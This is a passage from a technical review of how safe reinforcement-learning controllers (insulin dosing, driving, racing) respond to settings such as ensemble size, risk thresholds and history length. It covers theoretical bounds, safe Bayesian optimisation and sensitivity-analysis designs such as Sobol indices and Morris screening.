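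The scale of a plot causes a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues plot the bus results together with a variant that collapsed to about −926,000. On that scale, the difference between −434,000 for 20 critics and −458,000 for 40 is hard to see. The range of tested values matters as much. Ensemble size on HalfCheetah appears harmless if the horizontal axis starts at five critics, but potentially disastrous if it starts at two. Checking a claim of insensitivity therefore requires deciding what difference would be big enough to matter and whether it would be visible on the plot.

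### Tail risk in the driving controller

Unlike ensemble size, the driving controller's tail-risk level is a preference setting. For each action, every critic predicts a spread of 32 possible returns. The tail-risk level is the fraction of these returns, counted from the worst, that the controller averages. At 1.0 it averages all 32, at 0.25 the worst eight, and at 0.1 roughly the worst three.

Suppose the car can wait at a junction for a guaranteed return of 40, or pull out. If 30 of the 32 predictions for pulling out are 60 and the other two are −50, the average is about 53, so a controller with a level of 1.0 pulls out. The worst eight average 32.5, so a controller with a level of 0.25 waits. If only one prediction is −50 and the rest are 60, the worst eight average about 46, and the car pulls out at a level of 0.25. The worst three average about 23, so it still waits at a level of 0.1.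 With a level that low, a single bad prediction can keep the car at the junction indefinitely.

Much as this example would suggest, Li and colleagues found that lower levels generally reduced violations, but a very low level made the car treat normal situations as dangerous and freeze. The car had more violations at 1.0. They call 0.25 the best compromise, which is a judgement about how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a crash. A company running ambulances and one running delivery vans could reasonably choose different values from the same curve.

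Someone who plotted only violations could miss the freezing. Li and colleagues also tested a version of their controller in which the safety filter, which corrects dangerous actions, had a fixed strictness. In ordinary traffic, this version had violations in 4.6 per cent of episodes, and the full controller in 4.5 per cent. But the fixed version got stuck in 86.2 per cent of episodes, compared with 3.2 per cent for the full controller.

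Changing the tail-risk level in the sweep changes two parts of the controller. The full controller's safety filter becomes stricter when the critics' uncertainty is high, and it calculates that uncertainty from the same worst fraction of predictions. A lower level therefore affects both which action the car chooses and how heavily the filter corrects it. Li and colleagues note that very low levels also make the uncertainty estimates fluctuate more, which makes sense if each estimate depends on about three predictions. This makes it hard to say whether the car freezes at 0.1 because it chooses actions too pessimistically or because its filter has become erratic. Keeping the filter's level at 0.25 while varying the level the car uses to choose actions could separate the two effects.

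### A coefficient that barely mattered and a threshold that did

Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained a safety critic, a network that estimates the probability that an action will lead to a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot falling over. They trained it to overestimate this probability so that the robot would be careful while exploring. A coefficient controls how strongly training pushes the estimates upwards. They tried setting this coefficient to 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found "nearly same performance".

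The evidence is one sentence in an appendix, with no figures. Three values across a hundredfold range can't rule out a bad region between them. "Performance" might mean task reward, failures or both.

A plausible reason for the result is the way the robot chooses actions. In the practical version the paper describes, the robot draws up to 100 candidate actions and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk among those that pass a threshold, or the lowest overall if none passes. A coefficient that raised all the estimates by a similar amount would leave their order unchanged, so the robot would choose the same action. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the estimates also enter the training objective, where the coefficient can still affect how the robot learns.

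Bharadhwaj and colleagues did expect trouble at very high values. They point out that if the critic overestimates risk too much, no action will pass and the robot will keep drawing candidates forever, so they limit it to 100 candidates. Without this limit, the algorithm's performance may well drop sharply at some point, but the limit prevents that drop in the version they tested. The insulin shields may mask a drop in the same way, though here the designers explain what the safeguard is for.

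Changing the permitted failure probability had a different effect. With a stricter limit, the robots failed less often in all the plotted tasks but learned more slowly. Even a limit of zero didn't prevent failures, because the critic was inaccurate early in training and had to learn from some failures. Average failures fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. An operator could use this setting to choose between faster learning and fewer failures, but couldn't rely on the limit before then.

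### A danger threshold tested with one seed

Tetteh and Fleming's racing car gets its danger signal from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP scores each camera frame by its similarity to phrases such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The median score was about 0.48 in safe stretches and 0.63 in unsafe ones, and the default danger threshold is 0.5.

It would be natural to assume that a frame scoring above 0.5 makes the car brake, but the threshold works much less directly. During training, the algorithm averages the scores over a whole batch of driving and adjusts λ, the weight on cost. The published rule is

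λ ← λ + 0.035 × (cost − 25) + 0.01 × (average score − threshold),

with λ never going below zero. If cost is one unit over the budget of 25, the first adjustment adds 0.035. If every frame scores 0.63, the second adds only 0.0013. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 would change each update by 0.001. Unless the software rescales these terms, the threshold should have very little influence over that range.

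Another experiment in the paper supports this. When Tetteh and Fleming removed the second adjustment, average cost on the barricade track went from 40.2 to 40.7, far too small a difference to distinguish from chance with three seeds. They report that λ rises faster early in training with the adjustment present, and one more of the three seeds stayed within budget. But if removing the adjustment changes cost so little, a flat curve for its threshold wouldn't be surprising and wouldn't show that the threshold was chosen well. Before any sweep, it is worth removing the part that the setting controls to see whether the outcome changes.

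They attribute the results of the threshold sweep to false alarms at low values and missed chances to act early at high values. They call the curves "illustrative pilot sweeps", and the caution is justified, because they trained only one seed at each value. Five seeds of the full controller at a single configuration produced average costs from 16.1 to 32.6 and returns from 15.8 to 52.5, so the cost measured for a threshold with one seed could fall on either side of the budget by chance.

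Their advice for a new task is to set the threshold to the median score in unsafe stretches of driving. On their own task this gives 0.63, not 0.5. If safe frames score 0.48 and unsafe ones 0.63, a threshold of 0.5 leads the adjustment to increase the weight on cost once about 13 per cent of frames are unsafe. With a threshold of 0.63, nearly every batch would average below it, and the adjustment would reduce the weight on cost even during quite dangerous driving. The reduction would be small, for the reasons above, but in the wrong direction for a mechanism meant to anticipate collisions.

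The scores also shift between tasks. In a simulator with dense traffic, the average score was about 0.60 for all five training seeds. A threshold of 0.5 there would push λ upwards in almost every update, whether or not that stretch of driving was unusually dangerous. Even a careful sweep on the racing track couldn't show that 0.5 is a sensible value in traffic.

### Why a longer history can make a controller worse

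All four of these controllers choose actions from the current observation, so they have no history length to vary. In controllers that do use a history, extra history can make performance worse, because networks often learn to use the wrong part of it even though they could learn to ignore it.

The best-known case is a controller that learns by imitating recorded human behaviour. If a recorded driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds and then pulls away, with ten actions recorded per second, the right action is the same as the previous one for 299 of the 300 steps. A network that receives its past actions can therefore predict the driver almost perfectly by copying the last action, without learning what a traffic light means. On the road, it stops at the first red light and stays there, which researchers call the copycat problem. A network that receives only the current image can't copy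 its last action, so it has to learn about the light.

The safety version of this problem is worse. People who brake for a pedestrian usually keep braking for a second or two, so most braking steps follow other braking steps. A network trained to copy these drivers learns to continue braking but not to start.

Leaving past actions out of the history doesn't necessarily solve this, because two successive images reveal the car's speed, and the speed reveals much of what the driver was doing. The damage could therefore appear as soon as the history goes from one observation to two, and then stay about the same. In that case, a sweep that started at four observations would produce a flat curve even though the damage was present.

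Copying also makes the usual offline measure misleading, because a longer history may improve such a network's predictions of the recorded actions even as its driving gets worse. Anyone sweeping history length in an imitator should let each version drive and count collisions and failures to start moving. They could also change only the past actions in a recorded situation and see whether the controller's next action changes.

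The glucose controller is less exposed to this problem because it learns from rewards, and repeating the last dose would earn a poor reward whenever that dose was wrong. Its flat curve for history length may be sound, but using that result to choose a history length for a controller trained by imitation would be risky. A longer history can also hurt a reward-trained controller, because the controller has to learn to use more inputs from the same amount of experience. If long histories do badly in a sweep, repeating the run with more training would help to tell whether the history itself is harmful or the network needed longer to learn.

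### The neighbourhood of a default

A good one-at-a-time sweep shows how a controller behaves near its defaults, which is useful because many engineers will change only one setting. But the sweep has to include the controller they will use.

Zhang and colleagues state that they ran the RE-SAC sweeps with different base settings from their main controller. The main controller scored 19,661 on HalfCheetah and 16,273 on Ant, higher than any configuration in the five sweeps. It uses an independence ratio of 0.75, but the sweep configuration with that ratio scored only 4,564 on Ant, so the other settings, or chance variation between runs, evidently made a big difference. The sweeps therefore show the effect of changing settings around those of some weaker controllers, and it is unclear how much of that carries over to the main one.

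Using a sweep to choose the default creates another problem, because the value that does best probably does so partly by luck. This may have affected the glucose threshold. Li and colleagues picked five critics and a tail-risk level of 0.25 because those values did best, and Zhang and colleagues used their sensitivity results to correct the independence ratio. Running fresh seeds at the chosen value and its neighbours would give a fairer estimate.

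Li and colleagues don't describe how quickly violations rise just above the tail-risk default of 0.25, the same gap as in the glucose threshold sweep. Running perhaps ten seeds per value between 0.2 and 0.4, and plotting violations and freezing separately, could fill it.

Even an excellent set of sweeps covers only a small fraction of the possible controllers. Zhang and colleagues tested 25 configurations on each robot, but the values they chose for the five settings could be combined in 3,000 ways. Most of those combinations are of no interest, but some are likely to come up in practice. For example, a cautious operator might lower the driving controller's tail-risk level from the default of 0.25 to 0.1. Each critic's judgement would then depend on about three predictions instead of eight, and averaging over five critics might no longer be enough, even if it is plenty at the default. Only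 an experiment that varied the tail-risk level and the number of critics together would reveal this.

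## What theory predicts about history length, ensemble size and thresholds

Nobody can test every combination of settings, but mathematical results offer some guidance on what shape a sensitivity curve should have and which settings are likely to interact. They are much less helpful for choosing specific values, because they depend on constants that are unknown for a real patient or robot.

### History length

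Liu and colleagues prove a limit on the error in their controller's value estimates that comes from using only the last W steps. They assume that the probability of any event involving the hidden state, when computed from the last W steps, differs by at most Cγ^W from the probability computed from the complete record. C is a constant, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old information stops mattering. If γ is 0.5, each extra step of history halves the largest possible difference.

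An observer with the wrong probabilities expects the wrong reward, and this error recurs at every future step. The discount factor β sets how much those steps count, since a reward k steps away has a weight of β^k. An error of one unit at every step therefore adds up to 1/(1 − β). The errors also carry over into the estimates of later decisions, which contributes the same factor again. The result is

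error from truncating the history ≤ K × γ^W / (1 − β)²,

where K combines C with the steepness of the reward.

With γ = 0.5 and the default W of 8, γ^W is about 0.0039. The limit is 0.39K if β is 0.9 and 39K if β is 0.99. The theory doesn't specify γ or β, so the table also includes two slower rates of forgetting.

| γ | Limit at W = 8, β = 0.9 | Limit at W = 8, β = 0.99 | History needed for a limit of 0.39K at β = 0.99 |
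|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39K | 39K | 15 steps (45 minutes) |
| 0.9 | 43K | 4,305K | 97 steps (4.9 hours) |
| 0.97 | 78K | 7,837K | 334 steps (16.7 hours) |

At three minutes a step, a β of 0.9 means looking about half an hour ahead, and 0.99 means about five hours. Insulin acts for hours, so a glucose controller needs a β closer to 0.99. If old information loses half its importance every hour or so, γ is about 0.97, and the bound requires most of a day of history. No problem appeared in the sweep with only 24 minutes, but this doesn't contradict the bound, which is an upper limit on the error. The real error may be far below it. The proof also covers a controller that has only the history window, while the one in the experiment also receives insulin on board.

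K is probably larger than the value in the proof. Liu and colleagues multiply the difference in probabilities by the slope of the reward, but the slope must also be multiplied by a distance to give an error. If the reward changes by 0.01 per mg/dL and glucose can range from 40 to 400 mg/dL, the multiplier should be 3.6, not 0.01. This correction raises the upper bound on the error without changing the bound's shape.

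Each extra step of history should remove the same fraction of the remaining truncation error, so performance should improve quickly, then slowly, and level off where other errors dominate. A designer can use this pattern to estimate the benefit of a longer history without knowing K, γ or β. Suppose that lengthening the history from 4 to 8 steps adds 10 points of time in range, and going from 8 to 12 adds another 5. If the pattern continues, the next four-step increases will add 2.5 points, 1.25 points and so on, so all the history beyond 12 steps will add only about 5 more points.

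The pattern doesn't have to continue, though. If a robot saw 50 steps ago which of two doors was locked, a history of 10, 20 or 40 steps doesn't help it, but a history of 51 steps helps a great deal. The forgetting assumption allows this if C is large enough. A sweep from 10 to 40 steps would produce a flat curve, which someone could easily mistake for evidence that 10 steps were enough.

Other results on finite memory also support the general shape. Yu and Bertsekas proved in 2008 that, in problems judged by long-run average cost, a policy with a long enough finite window can get arbitrarily close to the best possible one, but they didn't say how long the window must be. Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, linked the error to the window's length. Their version of γ is (1 − m)(2 − n), where m measures how little the next hidden state depends on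 the current one and n measures how little the sensor's readings depend on the hidden state. Each is 1 when there is no dependence. When this version of γ is below 1, the error shrinks exponentially as the window grows.

This formula can call for a longer window when the sensor is more accurate. *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (2024) includes an example with four hidden states and a two-valued sensor that errs with probability ε. (POMDPs, or partially observable Markov decision processes, are the standard mathematical model of control with hidden states.) In this example m is 0.5 and n is 2ε, so Kara and Yüksel's factor is 1 − ε. A sensor that errs 10 per cent of the time gives 0.9, and one that errs 1 per cent of the time gives 0.99, which calls for a window about ten times as long. A better sensor probably doesn't need more memory. The formula accounts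 for the forgetting caused by noise and random changes, but not for how much a good reading reveals.

*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) proves that short history windows are enough when sensor readings are informative. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) restates the required length, which grows slowly with the desired accuracy but at least quadruples when the sensor is half as informative. The formula also contains an unspecified constant, so an engineer can't use it to choose between 8 steps and 80.

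*Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a formula with every constant filled in, which shows how loose these guarantees can be. The method is tested on a task with two hidden states and windows of one to five steps, and the best achievable value rises with window length. The forgetting factor for this task is 0.9975 per step. If β is 0.9, the formula requires a window of about 2,760 steps to guarantee a value within one unit of the best possible. For a five-step window, it bounds the truncation error at 396 units, although the values of the best and worst possible policies can't differ by more than 20.

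Their theorem also covers the drawback of a long history, which the truncation bound leaves out. The method counts how often each window of observations and actions occurs, and the number of possible windows grows exponentially with their length. In the test task, each extra step multiplies the data needed to guarantee a given accuracy by more than 14,000. The amount needed in practice is surely far lower, but the trend is believable. With a fixed amount of data, a longer history should help at first and then start to hurt, so a plateau may well have an upper end too.

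One way around this is to give the controller running averages instead of a window. Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, study averages in which each observation's weight decays exponentially with age, and prove that in some environments learning with them takes far less data than learning with windows. Insulin on board is computed in much the same way, but from doses instead of observations. If it supplies most of the glucose controller's information about the past, its decay rate corresponds to history length and is the setting to sweep.

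### Why more critics can mean more optimism

Whether an ensemble makes this glucose controller more cautious depends on the predicted risk, as simple algebra shows.

Suppose the critics' estimates for a dose follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The highest of M independent estimates is on average kσ above the mean, and the lowest is kσ below it. The factor k depends only on M. It is 0.56 for 2 critics, 1.16 for 5, 1.54 for 10 and 1.87 for 20. The mixed value, which weights the highest estimate by 1 − ρ and the lowest by the predicted risk ρ, is then on average

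(1 − ρ)(μ + kσ) + ρ(μ − kσ) = μ + (1 − 2ρ)kσ.

Below a risk of 0.5, disagreement among the critics raises a dose's value. Above 0.5 it lowers it.

| Critics | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.56σ | +0.28σ | 0 | −0.28σ |
| 5 | +1.16σ | +0.58σ | 0 | −0.58σ |
| 10 | +1.54σ | +0.77σ | 0 | −0.77σ |
| 20 | +1.87σ | +0.93σ | 0 | −0.93σ |

With the default threshold of 0.25, every dose that passes the filter gets a bonus of at least half of kσ. The pessimistic half of the formula never affects a choice, because the filter removes the doses it would apply to and the fallback does not use the critics. Among the admitted doses, the controller favours those its critics disagree about, and adding critics strengthens this preference.

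The number of critics can change which dose the patient gets. Suppose a small dose has a mean estimate of 7, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a risk of 0.05, and a larger one has a mean of 6.5, a standard deviation of 1 and a risk of 0.20. With five critics, the average mixed values are 7.21 and 7.20, so the controller slightly prefers the small dose. With ten, they are 7.28 and 7.42, so it prefers the larger dose, which has four times the risk. If the threshold were 0.1, the filter would remove the larger dose and the number of critics wouldn't matter. The threshold and the ensemble size therefore interact, and a sweep of ensemble size at a strict threshold may miss an effect that appears at a looser one.

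Liu and colleagues reach a similar formula for very large ensembles, in which the mixed value ends up shifted away from the correct value. They call the shift a "conservative regularizer". For a dose with a risk of 0.25, the shift is conservative only if the critics' largest underestimates are more than three times as big as their largest overestimates. This seems unlikely, since methods that repeatedly pick the action with the highest estimate tend to overestimate.

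This is consistent with the flat curve in the glucose sweep, provided σ is small. With five critics, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates averages 2.33σ. If the logged gap is typically 0.5, σ is about 0.21, and going to 20 critics would raise a dose's value by at most about 0.15. If the two best doses usually differ by more than that, extra critics will rarely change which dose is chosen. This check requires only one trained controller.

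Liu and colleagues give a different argument for why a few critics are enough. They prove that, with M critics, the chance that the correct value lies outside the range of the critics' estimates is at most p₊^M + p₋^M, where p₊ and p₋ are the largest probabilities that a critic estimates too high or too low. If both are one half, the chance is at most about 6 per cent with five critics and 0.2 per cent with ten.

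The proof assumes that the critics' errors are independent, but critics that learn from the same records are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If the errors are normally distributed and half the variance of each critic's error comes from a part that all of them share, the chance of missing the correct value is exactly 2/(M + 1).

| Critics | Chance of missing, independent errors | Chance of missing, half the variance shared |
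|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 9.5% |

Disagreement among critics can only reveal errors they don't share. If all five critics learned from a teacher that never gave a large dose late at night, their estimates for such a dose might be close together and all be wrong.

### SAC-N and its 500 critics

In SAC-N, an older method, the ensemble size works almost purely as a caution setting, and some tasks needed a very large ensemble. SAC-N is used for offline reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from a fixed set of records and can't try actions itself. If it overestimates an action that the records don't contain, it has no way to correct the error. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) raised the number of critics in soft actor-critic from two to N. Both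 the training target and the choice of action use the lowest estimate, so the value of an action is about μ − kσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the critics' estimates. Because k increases with N, adding critics always makes the method more pessimistic.

On records from a mediocre controller for a one-legged hopping robot, the standard method with two critics scored 0.8, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert. SAC-N scored 100.3, but needed 500 critics to learn stably. For data from the same robot that included a controller's whole learning history, five or fewer were enough. An experimenter who saw scores level off from five critics upwards on this more varied data would have badly underestimated the number needed for the mediocre controller's records.

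Going from 2 critics to 500 raises k only from 0.56 to about 3.04, so 250 times as many critics give roughly five times the penalty per unit of disagreement. An and colleagues traced the problem to σ. Near the recorded actions, the critics' estimates rose and fell in similar directions, so the estimates differed little for some unfamiliar actions, and only a very large k made the penalty big enough. Adding a training term that makes the critics' slopes differ more gave similar scores with fewer than 50 critics on the hopping tasks.

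Later work found other ways to reduce the number of critics needed. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) used larger training batches, which made smaller ensembles work without the extra term. SAC-N's need for hundreds of critics is therefore mostly of historical interest, although *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as often requiring a large ensemble. It is still worth recording how much the critics disagree as well as how many there are, because five critics that disagree usefully may provide more caution than 50 that are nearly identical.

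### Prediction error moves the threshold

Suppose a controller's risk predictions are always within ε of the true risk, and it admits a dose only if the predicted risk is at most τ. The true risk of an admitted dose can then be as high as τ + ε, which Liu and colleagues describe as an inflated threshold. With a threshold of 0.25 and an error of up to 0.05, the true limit is 0.30. A designer who wants a true limit of 0.25 has to set the threshold at 0.20, and the controller may then refuse doses whose true risk is barely above 0.15.

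The error matters most for strict thresholds. If ε is 0.05, a threshold of 0.01 allows a true risk of up to 0.06, six times the stated limit. Even a threshold of zero would allow up to 0.05. A sweep comparing 0.01 with 0.02 would then provide little evidence about which is better, and improving the predictions would be more useful.

To show how ε shrinks with more data, Liu and colleagues use a standard formula for estimating one fixed probability from n independent cases. At 95 per cent confidence, it gives an ε of 0.043 for 1,000 cases, 0.014 for 10,000 and 0.004 for 100,000. These figures are too low for a controller, which must predict accurately for every history and every dose at once. Readings taken minutes apart from one patient are also far from independent, so 10,000 of them carry less information than 10,000 independent cases.

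More data can't remove all the error, because a controller with a short history can't distinguish between patients whose last W steps look the same. It learns their average risk, which is too low for some of them. Liu and colleagues assume that ε goes to zero as data accumulate, which isn't true in general for a fixed window. Under their own forgetting assumption, the window can add up to Cγ^W to the error. With C = 1 and γ = 0.5, that is 0.004 for a history of eight steps and 0.06 for four. A designer who halved the history from eight steps to save computing time could raise the true limit from about 0.25 to 0.31 without changing the threshold.

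An average error can't replace ε. A dose is more likely to pass the filter when the controller underestimates its risk, so errors are probably worse on the doses it gives than overall.

A threshold also applies to each decision separately, and a controller that acts every three minutes makes 480 decisions a day. If each decision carried a true risk of 0.001 and violations were independent, the chance of at least one violation in a day would be about 38 per cent.

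### A confidence multiplier that nobody can tune safely

The factor k in an ensemble is a confidence multiplier that sets how many standard deviations of uncertainty to add or subtract. A designer controls it only indirectly, through the number of critics. Safe Bayesian optimisation uses such a multiplier directly, and its safety guarantee depends on choosing it correctly.

The method is meant for tuning a machine by trial and error when even one bad trial would be harmful. Each trial tests one configuration, such as a set of gains for a robot arm, and returns a noisy score. No trial may have a true score below a safety limit. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, fits a statistical model that gives every untested configuration an estimated score and a standard deviation. It subtracts the multiplier times the standard deviation from the estimated score, and uses the resulting cautious estimates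 to decide which configurations are safe to try.

Theory supplies a multiplier that keeps the cautious estimates below the true scores with high probability. The multiplier is the sum of a term calculated from the data and an upper bound on the unknown score function's "norm", which is roughly a measure of how large and wiggly the function is. Nobody has a practical way to derive that bound for a real machine. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they know of used a rule of thumb instead, such as a multiplier of 2, 3 or 4.

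One test used 100 artificial score functions, each with a norm of 10, and 10,000 random data sets drawn from each. With a multiplier of 2, the true function went outside the model's uncertainty band in 27 per cent of cases on average. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points, so the band must have been reliable for some functions and nearly useless for others.

They then ran the algorithm itself, again with 100 functions and 10,000 runs on each. Performance in the table is how far the final choice got from the safety limit towards the best possible score.

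| Method | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never got started | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm bound of 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Norm bound of 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm bound of 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

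A norm bound that is too low leads to violations, and one that is too high often leaves the algorithm stuck at its starting point. Even with the correct bound, almost a third of the runs never left the starting point. The averages also greatly understate the risk for some functions. A team that tried a multiplier of 2 on a few typical functions might see no violations and then use it on a machine where more than a quarter of runs have them.

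Fiedler and colleagues point out that designers can't tune a sensitive safety setting as they would other settings, because the safety requirement applies from the first trial. The only way to discover that a multiplier is too small is to have the accident it was supposed to prevent. If a method needs such a setting to be finely tuned, that is a reason not to rely on the method at all.

The first remedy, Real-β-SafeOpt, calculates the multiplier properly from the data but still needs the norm bound. The second, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), doesn't use the multiplier for safety, but needs a limit L on how fast the score can change between configurations and a limit E on the measurement noise. If a tested configuration has a measured score y, the true score at a distance d from it is at least y − E − Ld. The algorithm tries a new configuration only if this lower bound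 is at or above the safety limit. For example, with a measured score of 5, noise of at most 0.1, a score that changes by at most 2 per unit of distance and a safety limit of 4, every configuration within 0.45 units is safe.

The multiplier now affects only which of the safe configurations the algorithm tries next. A poor value can waste trials but can't cause a violation. Fiedler and colleagues have therefore turned a safety setting into a performance setting, which engineers are free to tune. The glucose controller's shields may do something similar for history length, but they lack a proof like LoSBO's.

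LoSBO still depends on L and E. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that both limits are unknown in practice and that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. It proposes estimating the norm from data instead, as *PACSBO* (2024) does. Fiedler and colleagues had already argued that engineers often know how quickly a machine's behaviour can change, while hardly anyone has an intuition about the norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) likewise concludes that safety can't currently be ensured in practice if it depends on a norm bound.

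The experiments don't settle this disagreement, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true functions and added 10 per cent. LoSBO's zero violations follow from its proof when L is right, and the table has no results for an L that is too low. In the example above, if the score could change by 4 per unit instead of the assumed 2, a configuration 0.45 units away could score as low as 3.1, below the limit of 4.

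## Experiments that vary several settings together

With three values per setting, a one-at-a-time sweep tests 7 of the 27 combinations of three settings and 11 of the 243 combinations of five. It never changes two settings at once, so it can't detect interactions, where the effect of one setting depends on the value of another, as with the glucose controller's risk threshold and number of critics.

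### A dangerous corner that sweeps miss

The numbers in this example are invented. A controller has two settings with three values each, and the table gives the percentage of episodes with a violation.

| Risk threshold | History of 4 steps | History of 8 steps | History of 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 0.35 | 18% | 4% | 4% |

A pattern like this could happen in practice, because a short history makes risk predictions less accurate and a loose threshold lets more of those mistakes through. If the defaults are in the centre of the table, a sweep of the threshold covers the middle column and a sweep of the history length covers the middle row. Both curves are flat at 4 per cent, so the experimenter would report that neither setting matters. An operator who then loosened the threshold and also shortened the history to save computing time would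 get more than four times as many violations.

A full factorial design, which tests every combination, would find the corner here with nine configurations. For two settings, functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) then splits the outcome into four parts:

f(x₁, x₂) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂).

f₀ is the average over the whole table, which is 5.56 per cent. f₁ is the change in the average that comes from fixing the first setting at x₁. The average for a history of 4 steps is 8.67 per cent, so f₁ is 3.11 points there, and f₂ is also 3.11 points for a threshold of 0.35. Adding these up predicts 11.78 per cent in the corner. The actual rate is 18 per cent, and the missing 6.22 points are the interaction, f₁₂.

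If the settings vary independently, the variances of the parts add up to the variance of the outcome, as Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) explain in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*. Sobol indices express them as shares. The first-order index of setting i is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y),

where E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average outcome Y for each value of that setting. The total index adds every interaction that involves setting i. It equals

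Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all settings except i)] / Var(Y),

the share of the variance that remains, on average, once all the other settings are known.

In the example, the total variance is 19.4. Each setting alone contributes 4.8 and the interaction contributes 9.7, so the first-order indices are 0.25 each and the interaction's share is 0.5. The total indices are 0.75 each, and they add up to more than 1 because the interaction counts towards both. *Which Hyperparameters Matter?* (Aung, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley effects, which avoid the double counting by splitting each interaction equally among the settings involved, so each setting here would get 0.5.

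These shares would be the same whether the violation rate in the corner were 4.1 per cent or 90 per cent. They describe how the variance divides, not how much harm there is, so a report of Sobol indices also needs to include the violation rates. The shares also depend on the range of values tested. If the experiment had left out the 4-step history, every cell would have a violation rate of 4 per cent and there would be no variance to divide.

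### Morris screening and the cost of each design

The Morris method also changes one setting at a time, but it does so from many random starting points instead of one set of defaults. Each change gives an elementary effect,

dᵢ = [f(x with xᵢ increased by Δ) − f(x)] / Δ.

The average size of a setting's elementary effects, μ\*, measures how much the setting matters overall. *Mathematical modeling and sensitivity analysis of hypoxia-activated drugs* (2025) explains that μ\* uses absolute values because positive and negative effects could otherwise cancel out. The standard deviation of the effects, σ, measures how much they vary from place to place. A large σ could come from an interaction with other settings or from a curved response to the setting itself, and the method can't distinguish between the two.

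The invented table has six places where the history can be lengthened by one level. Doing so cuts violations by 14 points in one place and has no effect in the other five, so μ\* is 2.3 points and σ is 5.2. An experimenter using ten random starting points would have about a 16 per cent chance of missing the one step that cuts violations.

Estimating Sobol indices directly takes many more runs. The experimenter starts with N random configurations and makes a copy of each that differs only in setting i. The total index for setting i is half the average squared difference in outcome between each configuration and its copy, divided by the variance of the outcomes. The table gives the number of configurations for p settings and for five.

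| Design | Configurations | Five settings |
|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time sweep, three values | 2p + 1 | 11 |
| Definitive screening design | 2p + 1 (2p + 3 if p is odd) | 13 |
| Morris, 10 starting points | 10(p + 1) | 60 |
| Functional ANOVA through a fitted model | About 10p to 100p | 50 to 500 |
| Full factorial, three values | 3ᵖ | 243 |
| Sobol indices directly, N = 256 | N(p + 2) | 1,792 |

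With five seeds per configuration, direct Sobol estimates would need 8,960 training runs, which is out of reach for most learned controllers.

The definitive screening design needs only two more configurations than the sweep, but it changes nearly all the settings at once between low, middle and high values. For any two of the five settings, it tests each combination of extreme values twice, so it would test the invented dangerous corner twice, which the sweep would miss. However, thirteen results can't show which of many possible interactions caused a bad outcome. Francom and Nachtsheim cite work in which the analysis became much less reliable once the number of real effects exceeded about half the number of runs.

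They also compared several of these methods on a ten-input model of how metals deform. A screening design with 25 runs and the Morris method with 44 both identified the input that dominated the full Sobol analysis. A statistical model fitted to 1,000 runs gave nearly the same Sobol indices as a direct calculation with two million. But unlike controller training, their model always gives the same output for the same inputs.

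Studies of machine-learning settings usually fit a model first. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026) describes how functional ANOVA fits a model such as a random forest to the available results, then computes the shares of variance from that model. This method can reuse runs from an earlier search for good settings. But if few results lie near a small region of dangerous settings, the forest will probably average over that region and miss the danger.

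The results can also depend on how importance is measured. *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (2025) applied three measures of importance, including functional ANOVA, to controllers that play tasks in the video game *Doom*. The measures agreed statistically on two of the seven tasks but were largely inconsistent. The paper chose a measure that focuses on the best-performing tenth of configurations. That makes sense for someone who wants a high score, but a safety analyst also needs to know about the bad configurations.

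Random designs are an alternative to grids when there are many settings or when the useful range is unknown. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) studied the learning rate and one other setting in controllers that learn from recorded data. It tested 64 points chosen with a Sobol sequence, which spreads points evenly over the region. An 8 × 8 grid of 64 points would have tested only eight values of each setting. The study used five seeds per configuration and ten test episodes per evaluation. That may be enough to measure success rates, but a controller with a 4 per cent violation rate would complete ten episodes without a violation about two times in three.

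### How seed noise gets into the indices

In the direct method for total indices, chance variation between seeds is indistinguishable from the effect of a setting. Suppose the violation rate in the invented example varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the experimenter trains each configuration once with a fresh seed. The two settings' first-order indices then fall from 0.25 to 0.14, because the noise adds to the total variance, while their total indices rise from 0.75 to 0.86. A third setting with no effect would have a total index of 0.45.

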